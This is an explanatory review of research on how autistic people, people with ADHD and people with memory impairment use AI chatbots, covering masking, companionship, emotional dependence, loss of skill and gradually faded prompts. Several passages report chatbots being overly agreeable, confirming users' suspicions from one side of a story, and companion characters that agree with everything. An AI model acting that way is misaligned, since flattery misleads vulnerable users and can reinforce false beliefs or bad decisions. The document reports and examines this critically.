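Users also pasted in confusing messages and asked chatbots to look for hidden meanings. One relied on ChatGPT to recognise gaslighting, manipulation that makes people doubt their own judgement. This is risky because the chatbot has only the user's side of the story. If it tends to agree with the user, it may confirm a suspicion whether or not it is true.

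The same problem makes it hard to distinguish affirming someone's identity from reinforcing a delusion. One user first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic, and a professional confirmed it a year later. But a chatbot that agreed with everyone who suspected they were autistic would be wrong about those who were not.

"Reinforcing delusions" is also a strong label for the examples Ma and colleagues quote, which are mostly warnings that ChatGPT is too agreeable. None describes a person's delusion getting worse. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, found similar worries about overly affirming replies among users who included people with autism and ADHD. This makes it more believable that chatbots agree too readily, but does not show how often anyone is harmed.

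The conflict with a sense of justice is a moral objection to AI rather than an effect of using it. Ma and colleagues connect it with autism, but many non-autistic people object to AI for the same reasons, and the study did not compare the two groups. People who find AI useful but give it up on principle do lose practical help.

### Masking and AI-written replies

Masking takes effort because people have to keep monitoring and suppressing their natural behaviour. Carik and colleagues cite research that links frequent masking with depression, anxiety and burnout. A University of Trento analysis of more than 700,000 Reddit posts from autism communities also drew attention to the emotional strain of masking, according to Neuroscience News. These links do not prove that masking causes the distress, since people who are already anxious may mask more.

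An AI that rewrites messages takes over some of the monitoring involved in masking, but it still hides how the person would naturally write. AI-written replies should help if masking is harmful mainly because it is tiring, but they could make the harm worse if it comes from hiding oneself, because they make it easy to hide all the time. Users in the Reddit studies describe both relief and loss, and the studies don't show which explanation is right.

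Some neurodivergent users find chatbots a considerable relief. One autistic user found professional emails extremely hard to write and was glad that ChatGPT could supply rules that neurotypical people "seem to just know". Another compared an AI tone checker to a neurotypical friend who reads a draft, without the discomfort of asking one. Some also found that talking to ChatGPT gave them a rest from masking, because they could reply bluntly without causing offence.

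Others felt they were losing their own voice. This was the most common complaint about chatbots in Carik and colleagues' autism sample, though it appeared in only about ten entries. One user edited ChatGPT's drafts to sound more like their own writing. The person in Ma and colleagues' study who could no longer send an email alone had started using ChatGPT because it worked well. Eventually they felt that algorithms were interacting with people "through me", which they called "the ultimate masking".

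A dyslexic user disagreed, asking what use a personal voice is if the writing is full of errors. The answer may depend on the message. A routine office email has little room for personality, whereas a friend may value a blunt message because it sounds like the sender. It also matters who decides the content. The angry worker knew what they wanted from the colleague and changed only the tone, but the person who depended on ChatGPT for emails was asking it what to say.

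Ma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask users to outline what they want before it writes anything. They also propose that it leave a direct message unchanged and add a note explaining that the directness is a sign of honesty. The note would shift some of the adapting to the reader, as the double empathy view recommends, but it would also draw attention to a difference that some people prefer to keep private. The researchers have not yet tested either idea.

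### Lost threads and interruptions in ADHD

People with ADHD wrote about work far more often than about communication in Carik and colleagues' sample. Interviews show that many of them find conversation difficult all the same. Before building their headset, Zhang and colleagues interviewed four clinicians and 12 people with ADHD from a university, whose average age was 21. They asked about 15 common problems, including these:

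| Problem | People who reported it (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a turn to speak | 11 |
| Filtering or selecting information | 10 |
| Often changing the subject | 9 |
| Speaking fluently in long sentences | 8 |

One participant suddenly began talking about breakfast during a discussion of a group project. Another got stuck mid-sentence but could continue if someone guessed the missing word. Several changed the subject less often in formal settings.

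Ten of the 11 people who found it hard to wait their turn said they had learned over the years to control impulses such as interrupting. They improved through ordinary social experience, which is a reason to be careful about giving a younger person an assistant that manages turn-taking for them.

People may sometimes interrupt because they expect to forget what they want to say. In *Understanding Attentional Functioning in Adult Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder*, two participants lost track of their point while waiting to speak. One had forgotten it at least twice and turned to a phone for help. A one-word note might be enough to let someone wait their turn.

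These problems affect relationships. *Comparison of the burden of illness for adults with ADHD* reports that people in focus groups in seven countries described misunderstandings partly caused by forgetting and impulsive talking. The young adults in *Reflections on the manifestation of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder in girls* said that forgetting things and often changing the topic could annoy or upset their friends. In *I've really struggled but it does not seem to work*, teenagers said they irritated people by interrupting and by failing to do what others expected, which could look like negligence.

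A friend could easily take an unanswered message as negligence too. Zhang and colleagues' interviews covered spoken conversation, not forgotten replies. Forgetting to reply is a failure of prospective memory, so the trials of reminders suggest that a timed alert might help if the person answers when it appears.

Much of the design work on AI for ADHD concerns tasks rather than conversation. *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) describes an assistant that saves discussions and checklists so that a programmer can resume work without reconstructing it. *Designing AI That Adapts to Shifting Minds* (Maddox, 2026) reports on MATRIX, a career-support system that researchers at San Diego State University tested with professionals over two eight-week rounds. Both systems may help someone keep track of a project, but neither was designed to help during a live conversation.

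Zhang and colleagues designed their headset for live conversation. When they discussed possible designs with eight of their interviewees, some liked the idea of a discreet earpiece such as Memoro but worried about following a spoken prompt while someone else was talking. One said their brain "can't handle that". They preferred words on a display, so an earpiece that suits the man outside the shop might be a poor choice for someone with ADHD.

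*I Have ADHD. My AI Agent Is the Best and Worst Thing* (Jozefiak, 2026), a first-person account included here only as an illustration, describes a benefit and a drawback of offloading. Jozefiak says he dictates ideas to an AI agent as soon as they occur to him, so he does not have to keep them in mind, and the agent can start work on them while he does something else. But because starting a project became so easy, he began switching between tasks even more, and he now limits himself to three at a time. His account is about work, and he could not dictate a thought the same way while a friend was talking.

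### AI companions

Some autistic people use chatbots for company. About 30 of the 300 autism entries in Carik and colleagues' sample described a chatbot as someone to chat with, and about ten described it as a friend. One person, who was afraid of talking to people and had no friends, talked to ChatGPT every day. These conversations were their only social connection and made them feel less lonely.

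About five of the autism entries raised concerns about how chatbots might affect users' social lives. One user feared giving up real friends because ChatGPT was so much easier, and planned to set limits. Another thought that people who relied on such tools might lose social skills that were already weak.

A second personal account, also illustrative, comes from Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*. Elías López, a 34-year-old data analyst from Mexico, works night shifts and rarely talks to colleagues. He uses Paradot, an app with AI characters whose personalities he can adjust, and calls it "a training ground where I can feel safe". He practised talking about being autistic with the characters and then told people he knew, who reacted better than he had feared. He occasionally feels attracted to a character, but the feeling soon fades because its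 replies are predictable. He also dislikes that the characters agree with everything.

López used Paradot partly to practise conversation, and he had colleagues and friends to talk to afterwards. The person whose only social contact was ChatGPT had nobody to use their practice with. The same app could therefore help one user talk to other people and give another a reason to avoid them.

Catherine Lord, a psychologist who specialises in autism, told Scientific American that companion apps could deepen isolation if people use them without a trained therapist. She also wants developers to test them as rigorously as new medicines. Lynn Koegel, who was still running the Noora trial at the time, hoped that lonely people might one day feel more fulfilled after talking to an AI at home, but thought the goal should be success in real life. Noora is not a companion app, so the trial's results do not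 answer Lord's concern.

Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher who studies companion apps, worries that an agreeable character could encourage bad decisions. Human friends sometimes object, and learning to deal with that is part of keeping a friendship. Trials and surveys of loneliness among chatbot users test these hopes and fears better than individual stories do.

### What the accounts leave unknown

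The percentages in these studies describe posts about AI, so they don't measure how many autistic people or people with ADHD use chatbots in these ways. One enthusiast can write dozens of comments. People are also more likely to post about a crisis that ChatGPT helped them through, or a dependence that frightened them, than about the occasional email it helped them correct.

The posts also cannot show what caused a change. The person who could not send an email without ChatGPT may have lost confidence by relying on it, or may have relied on it more because their confidence was already falling. Without ChatGPT, the lonely user might have felt better after chatting with a stranger online, or might have found a friend.

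Some experiences are also largely missing from this research. Ma and colleagues think most of the people whose posts they studied were verbally fluent and comfortable with technology, so the findings may not apply to non-speaking autistic people or those who need more support. They could not confirm that the posters were autistic or had written the posts without AI. Carik and colleagues' data end in January 2024, before the release of today's far more capable models. People who tried a chatbot once and found it useless had little reason to write about it. Accounts are also missing from the friends and colleagues who received AI-written messages, some of whom may not know AI was involved.

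## Studies of dependence and lost skill

The Reddit user who could no longer send an email without asking ChatGPT may have lost a skill, or only the confidence to use it. Worries about dependence on AI tend to combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that memory weakens through disuse, that social skill weakens through lack of practice, and that users become emotionally attached.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
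|---|---|---|
| Memory weakens | After months with an aid, people learn and recall new material worse without it than similar people who never had it | They forget details that the aid had stored for them |
| Social skill weakens | After months with an aid, people handle conversations worse without it than similar people who never had it | They talk to fewer people |
| Users become attached | People whom researchers assign to use a chatbot come to need it emotionally and are distressed without it | They use it every day |

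A person could rely on an earpiece for every name they hear without feeling anything for it, or be very fond of a chatbot without getting worse at talking to people.

### Technology use and memory in later life

The "digital dementia" hypothesis is that a lifetime of using digital devices damages thinking. The opposite hypothesis, "technological reserve", is that using technology helps preserve it. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, compared the two using observational studies of people over 50. They found 136 relevant papers and could combine the results of 57, which covered 411,430 adults with an average age of 69. Scullin also led the trial of smartphone reminders described earlier.

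People who used digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment that non-users had (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). Odds compare the number of people who are impaired with the number who are not, so if 20 out of every 100 non-users were impaired, about 9.5 out of every 100 users would be. The studies that tracked when people declined gave a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.66 to 0.84), meaning that the rate of decline at any given time was about 26% lower among users than non-users.

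Both results contradict the digital dementia hypothesis, but they don't show that technology protects memory. Healthier, richer and better educated people use more technology and are also less likely to develop dementia. Benge and Scullin found that the links remained after allowing for demographic differences, socioeconomic status, health and signs of cognitive reserve, the brain's capacity to cope with ageing or damage. The links also held in the highest-quality studies. A later research brief lists social support among the other factors they tested (Benge and Scullin, 2026).

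It is harder to allow for early illness that nobody has diagnosed. People whose memory is beginning to fail may give up online banking, or never learn it, years before they see a doctor. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 40% of non-users and 20% of users have an undetected brain disease that makes them decline at four times the healthy rate. If the healthy rate is 1, the averages are:

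non-users: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

users: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

The ratio is 1.6 / 2.2, or 0.73, which is almost exactly the pooled result, even though technology had no effect. Long studies make this explanation less likely, because a disease already interfering with someone's computer use would usually become obvious within a few years. The longitudinal studies followed people for one to 18 years, with an average of about six.

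Newer studies mostly find the same pattern and have the same weakness. *The Associations Between Digital Exclusion and Physical or Cognitive Function* pooled two cohort studies and found that digitally excluded people developed dementia at 1.78 times the rate of others. Two other studies, on cognitive impairment, gave a similar estimate, but it was not statistically significant. Only two of the 31 studies in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function* reported hazard ratios, too few for the reviewers to combine.

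*Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* looked at people in the United States who started or stopped particular online activities. Those who took up online banking, social media or ordering medicine online declined more slowly in orientation, which includes knowing the date. Those who stopped shopping online declined faster in episodic memory, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.047). Studying changes within the same people is better than comparing different people, but someone may stop shopping online because their memory is getting worse.

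The large randomised trial of a tablet app for mild cognitive impairment avoids this problem, and it found no detectable benefit or harm to cognition. This result is a reason to doubt that technology protects memory as much as the observational studies suggest, although many participants hardly used the app.

None of this research is a good test of a conversational memory assistant. The studies measured general use of digital technology, and much of their follow-up came before chatbots were common. Learning to bank online takes mental effort, whereas an assistant that reminds someone of a neighbour's news saves them effort. So the research is good evidence against the broad fear that technology ruins memory, but someone who stopped trying to remember conversations could still get worse at remembering them.

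### Writing essays after using ChatGPT

Experiments that take an AI away and test people without it address the question more directly. The best known, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used a language model, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from participants' scalps and estimate how strongly different brain areas were working together. In a fourth session, with 18 of the participants, those who had used the language model wrote without it, and those who had had no tools used it.

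In the first three sessions, the AI group had the weakest brain connectivity and had difficulty quoting their own essays. When they later wrote unaided, they still showed less connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the participants were less mentally engaged, and call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

The fourth session provides the study's relevant evidence on dependence, but that evidence is weak. The former AI users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the group without tools had already practised three times. Nobody had tested the former AI users unaided at the start, so the study cannot show that they lost any skill. They may only have had less practice. Their difficulty with quotations is also limited evidence about memory in general, since people may not have paid much attention to sentences that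 an AI wrote for them.

*Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the study, estimates that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. It also notes that the study reports in one place that the former AI users quoted their fourth essay more accurately than the group who switched to AI, and in another place reports the reverse. The EEG analysis counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not mean that a group's brain activity was weak overall. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which does not fit the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt.

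Kosmyna cautioned in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that her study did not show "dumbness in the brain" and could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term.

*PAUSE* (2026) reports an analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with an automated tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained, probably because they learned less from exercises they handed over to AI. For a young person who is still learning how to talk to people, this failure to gain a skill is a greater danger than losing one.

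### Finding polyps after using AI

Research on endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, provides better evidence on whether people lose a skill they already have. During a colonoscopy, they look for growths called polyps, some of which could become cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and draw a box around a possible polyp.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the endoscopists found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

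Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find a loss of skill. In Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI assistance.

| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
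| Norway, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes can be compared with the Polish ones. The less experienced endoscopists did better with AI, but most of their apparent gain after they stopped using it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

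Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in some colonoscopies while doing others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. People may look less carefully when they are used to having help, then start looking carefully again once they know it has gone. If so, someone who uses a conversation aid might be at greatest risk on days when its battery is flat, rather than after giving it up.

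However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss. The margin of error for the experienced endoscopists would allow a fall from about 28% to 23%. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. They had also gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had learned without it. But the study included only six people and used existing records, so differences between the trainees could easily explain the result.

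### From essays and polyps to conversation

Essay writing and polyp detection are poor proxies for conversation in studies of lost skill. In conversation, each person has to respond quickly to someone who is also responding to them and may take offence, whereas an essay writer can pause. If one person misunderstands, the other can often correct it. Several replies to a neighbour's bad news may also be equally good, whereas a polyp is either present or not.

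People also differ in how much they practice without AI. The students in the tutoring study could hand over nearly every exercise of a certain kind to AI. Someone who uses AI to polish emails still talks unaided to family, colleagues and people in shops, which may protect their skill in speaking, though not necessarily in writing. A person who wears an assistant all day, or who has few conversations to begin with, would be less protected. The participants in these studies were also students and doctors, not people with memory impairment, autism or ADHD.

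AI assistance in endoscopy does resemble assistance in conversation in one way. A box around a polyp directs the doctor's attention, much as a prompt that a friend seems upset directs a listener's. A listener who is used to such prompts might stop watching for signs that a friend is upset, as the Polish endoscopists may have stopped watching for polyps.

To test directly for lost skill, researchers could lend people a prompting tool for several months, take it away, and have them talk to partners who do not know who had used it. The partners would rate how well each person listened and replied, and the researchers would compare these ratings with ratings of people who had never had the tool. Algahtani's follow-up is not a clear example of such a test because participants may still have had the browser tool. The Noora trial tested practice instead of live help.

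### Emotional attachment to a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on attachment described here. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. They measured loneliness, socialising with people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, which included feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it.

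Few participants seem to have been strongly attached at the start. After a week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Over the four weeks they became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

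People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and they socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so ChatGPT may not have been the cause. Someone having a bad month might see friends less and talk to ChatGPT more. Participants also used it very little, for 5.3 minutes a day on average and less than 28 minutes a day for the heaviest user. The trial therefore cannot show what happens to people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

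The comparisons between types of chatbot and conversation should be more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to each type. Voice users ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, though these advantages shrank among people who used ChatGPT more. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

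Even these results are flawed, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which itself depended on the type of chatbot. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If a more appealing voice makes people lonelier by keeping them talking for longer, the adjustment would hide part of that effect.

Fang and colleagues found that participants became more dependent if they had used companion chatbots before, were older, or trusted the chatbot more. The characteristics they discuss do not include autism or ADHD, so on these conditions their results show only an average across all participants. The effect could be better or worse for an autistic person who finds other people exhausting.

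People do not always become attached to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and did not come to see it as a friend, but Mitsuku was much less capable than today's chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed 439 chatbot users, those who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to be using a chatbot later. Using it for companionship at the start did not predict later use. The study links sustained use of chatbots for companionship to lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people, but it did not assign anyone to use a companion, so it cannot establish that this use was the cause.

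### AI friendship and loneliness in young people

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of them probably did not rely on AI as their only friend.

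The survey cannot show whether AI made anyone lonelier, as Gallup's researchers acknowledge. For example, a 16-year-old who has just moved to a new town and talks to a chatbot every night may have turned to it because she was lonely, or become lonelier because she stayed at home talking to it. Or the move may explain both her loneliness and her chatbot use, because it took away her friends and gave her more free evenings. Her answers to a survey taken at one time would be the same in each case.

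Neurodivergence could produce the same pattern. If autistic teenagers are lonelier because other pupils exclude them, and also find chatbots easier to talk to, loneliness and chatbot use would be correlated even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Separate results for autistic and non-autistic respondents would help to test this, but would not show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

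Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which people who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. If this is right, loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. But something that changed during the year, such as a divorce, could have affected both.

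### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked access to 36 sites.

Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations. A change of that size would make an average person less lonely than about 54% of the group. People in the two-week group also had more contact with others in person and felt more supported. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, when they were free to use AI again, they were still less lonely than the other group.

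These effects are small, and knowing which group they were in could have influenced participants' answers. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%). All participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they could not cope without it probably did not take part.

The experiment is still important because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not company. Some described asking family, friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI can reduce contact with people by removing reasons to ask them for help. People who had had accounts for longer benefited more from giving up ChatGPT, but people who used it for longer each day did not, which is a little surprising if time spent with AI makes people lonely.

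The same could happen with a memory assistant. The man outside the shop might otherwise have asked his wife, "What was the matter with next door's husband?" That would have reminded him of the news and given them something to talk about. An earpiece that answers discreetly would spare him embarrassment but remove his reason to ask her. But he may have nobody at home to ask, or he may have stopped asking because he is ashamed of forgetting. The participants in the experiment were ordinary ChatGPT users, and the researchers measured how much they socialised but didn't measure the quality of that contact.

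### When relying on an aid is worthwhile

Even if relying on an aid does weaken an ability, the aid may be worth it. This depends on what the person could do with practice, what they can do after relying on the aid, and how often the aid works. Suppose:

- p is how well they would do unaided if they kept practising
- d is how well they do without the aid after coming to rely on it
- a is how well they do with the aid
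- r is the share of conversations in which the aid works

Someone who relies on the aid does r × a + (1 − r) × d on average. This is better than p when

r > (p − d) / (a − d).

In the earlier invented example, a man recalled three of ten details without a device and eight with it. After six months, he recalled only two without it. Suppose the device caused the whole decline, so he would still recall three if he had kept practising. The threshold is then (3 − 2) / (8 − 2), or one-sixth, so he would be better off relying on the device if it worked in more than one conversation in six. If he had severe amnesia and practice could not help him, p and d would be equal and the threshold would be zero.

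The result is different for a nineteen-year-old with ADHD who is learning to tell whether a friend wants advice or just a listener. Suppose that on his own he would judge correctly seven times out of ten after practice, but only four times out of ten if he had relied on an assistant instead. With the assistant, he is right eight times out of ten. Relying on it gives better results only if it is available in more than (7 − 4) / (8 − 4), or three-quarters, of these conversations. An assistant that reads his text messages might meet that threshold for texting, but not for conversations at parties or at work. He also has decades of conversation ahead in which to use the skill.

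The formula leaves out several risks. It treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, although a person with amnesia may believe the wrong answer and act on it. It also assumes that the user knows how reliable the aid will be. A company can close a service or raise its price, and some users will not be able to keep paying for a subscription such as the CrossSense app's planned £50 a month. A company can also replace the model behind an assistant without changing how the app looks. In the audit by Wohn and colleagues, models differed widely in how much more cautious they became when a user disclosed autism, so a change of model could alter the advice a user receives about dating or parties without the user noticing.

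Emotional attachment makes losing a service harder. Someone who uses a chatbot only to check the tone of emails can switch to another one, but a person who thinks of it as their closest friend may grieve when the company changes the chatbot's personality, even if they can still talk to people as well as before.

### Fear of failure

Without help, many people would avoid conversations rather than practise them, so using an assistant does not necessarily mean they practise less. A man who has twice forgotten his neighbour's name may start crossing the road when he sees her, and an autistic worker who has been mocked for a blunt email may stop writing to colleagues at all. If an assistant gives them the confidence to try, they get more practice than they would have had without it.

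Some evidence supports this. One wife said her husband became more confident with the face-recognition watch, and participants in Algahtani's study reported much less anxiety about communicating. Elías López practised talking about his autism with AI characters before telling people he knew. But none of these reports shows that the help led people to talk more.

Confidence gained with an assistant's help may also not last without it. Therapists who treat anxiety use the term "safety behaviour" for something people do to get through a situation they fear, such as rehearsing every sentence. It can keep the fear going, because people credit it when nothing goes wrong. A worker who sends a hundred successful emails with ChatGPT's help may credit ChatGPT and still be just as afraid of writing one alone.

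Studies therefore need to measure whether help leads to more practice or less. Researchers could count how many conversations people start with and without the assistant, and test them unaided every few months. If people start more conversations and their unaided ability holds steady or improves, the help is working as its supporters hope. If they talk only when the assistant is on, and do worse each time they are tested without it, it has become a substitute for practice.

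### Gradually reducing prompts

Reducing help gradually, which therapists and teachers call "fading", is one way to get its benefit without losing practice. An assistant might begin by telling the nineteen-year-old that his friend probably wants sympathy. After he has managed several conversations well, it might only ask, "Advice or sympathy?" Later it might wait until he asks for help, and finally only discuss the conversation with him afterwards. If he starts to struggle, it could go back a step.

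Memory rehabilitation has used gradually reduced prompts since the 1980s. In the "method of vanishing cues", a person with memory impairment sees a definition with some letters of the word, and the teacher shows fewer letters as the person learns. Elizabeth Glisky, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving used it in 1986 to teach computer terms to people with memory disorders. The participants learned slowly, but eventually they could produce the words without the letters. However, what people learn this way can be closely tied to the wording used in training, and conversation rarely repeats the same wording.

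Reminders may not always need to be reduced gradually. Most people in the NeuroPage trial kept their gains after handing back the pager, even though the researchers had not cut down the reminders first.

AI tools could adjust their help more precisely than a pager can, as Haroon and Dogar proposed for their messaging app. A trial could test this by giving one group full suggestions throughout and another group gradually fewer, then comparing how both groups communicate without suggestions.

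Fading works only for things that a person can learn and will need again. The man outside the shop might learn his neighbour's name if his device first gave him the whole name, then the first syllable, then only the first letter. The device could not prepare him this way for next week's news. If he has a progressive dementia, he will probably need more help over time, and an assistant that kept reducing its prompts would withdraw them as his need grew.
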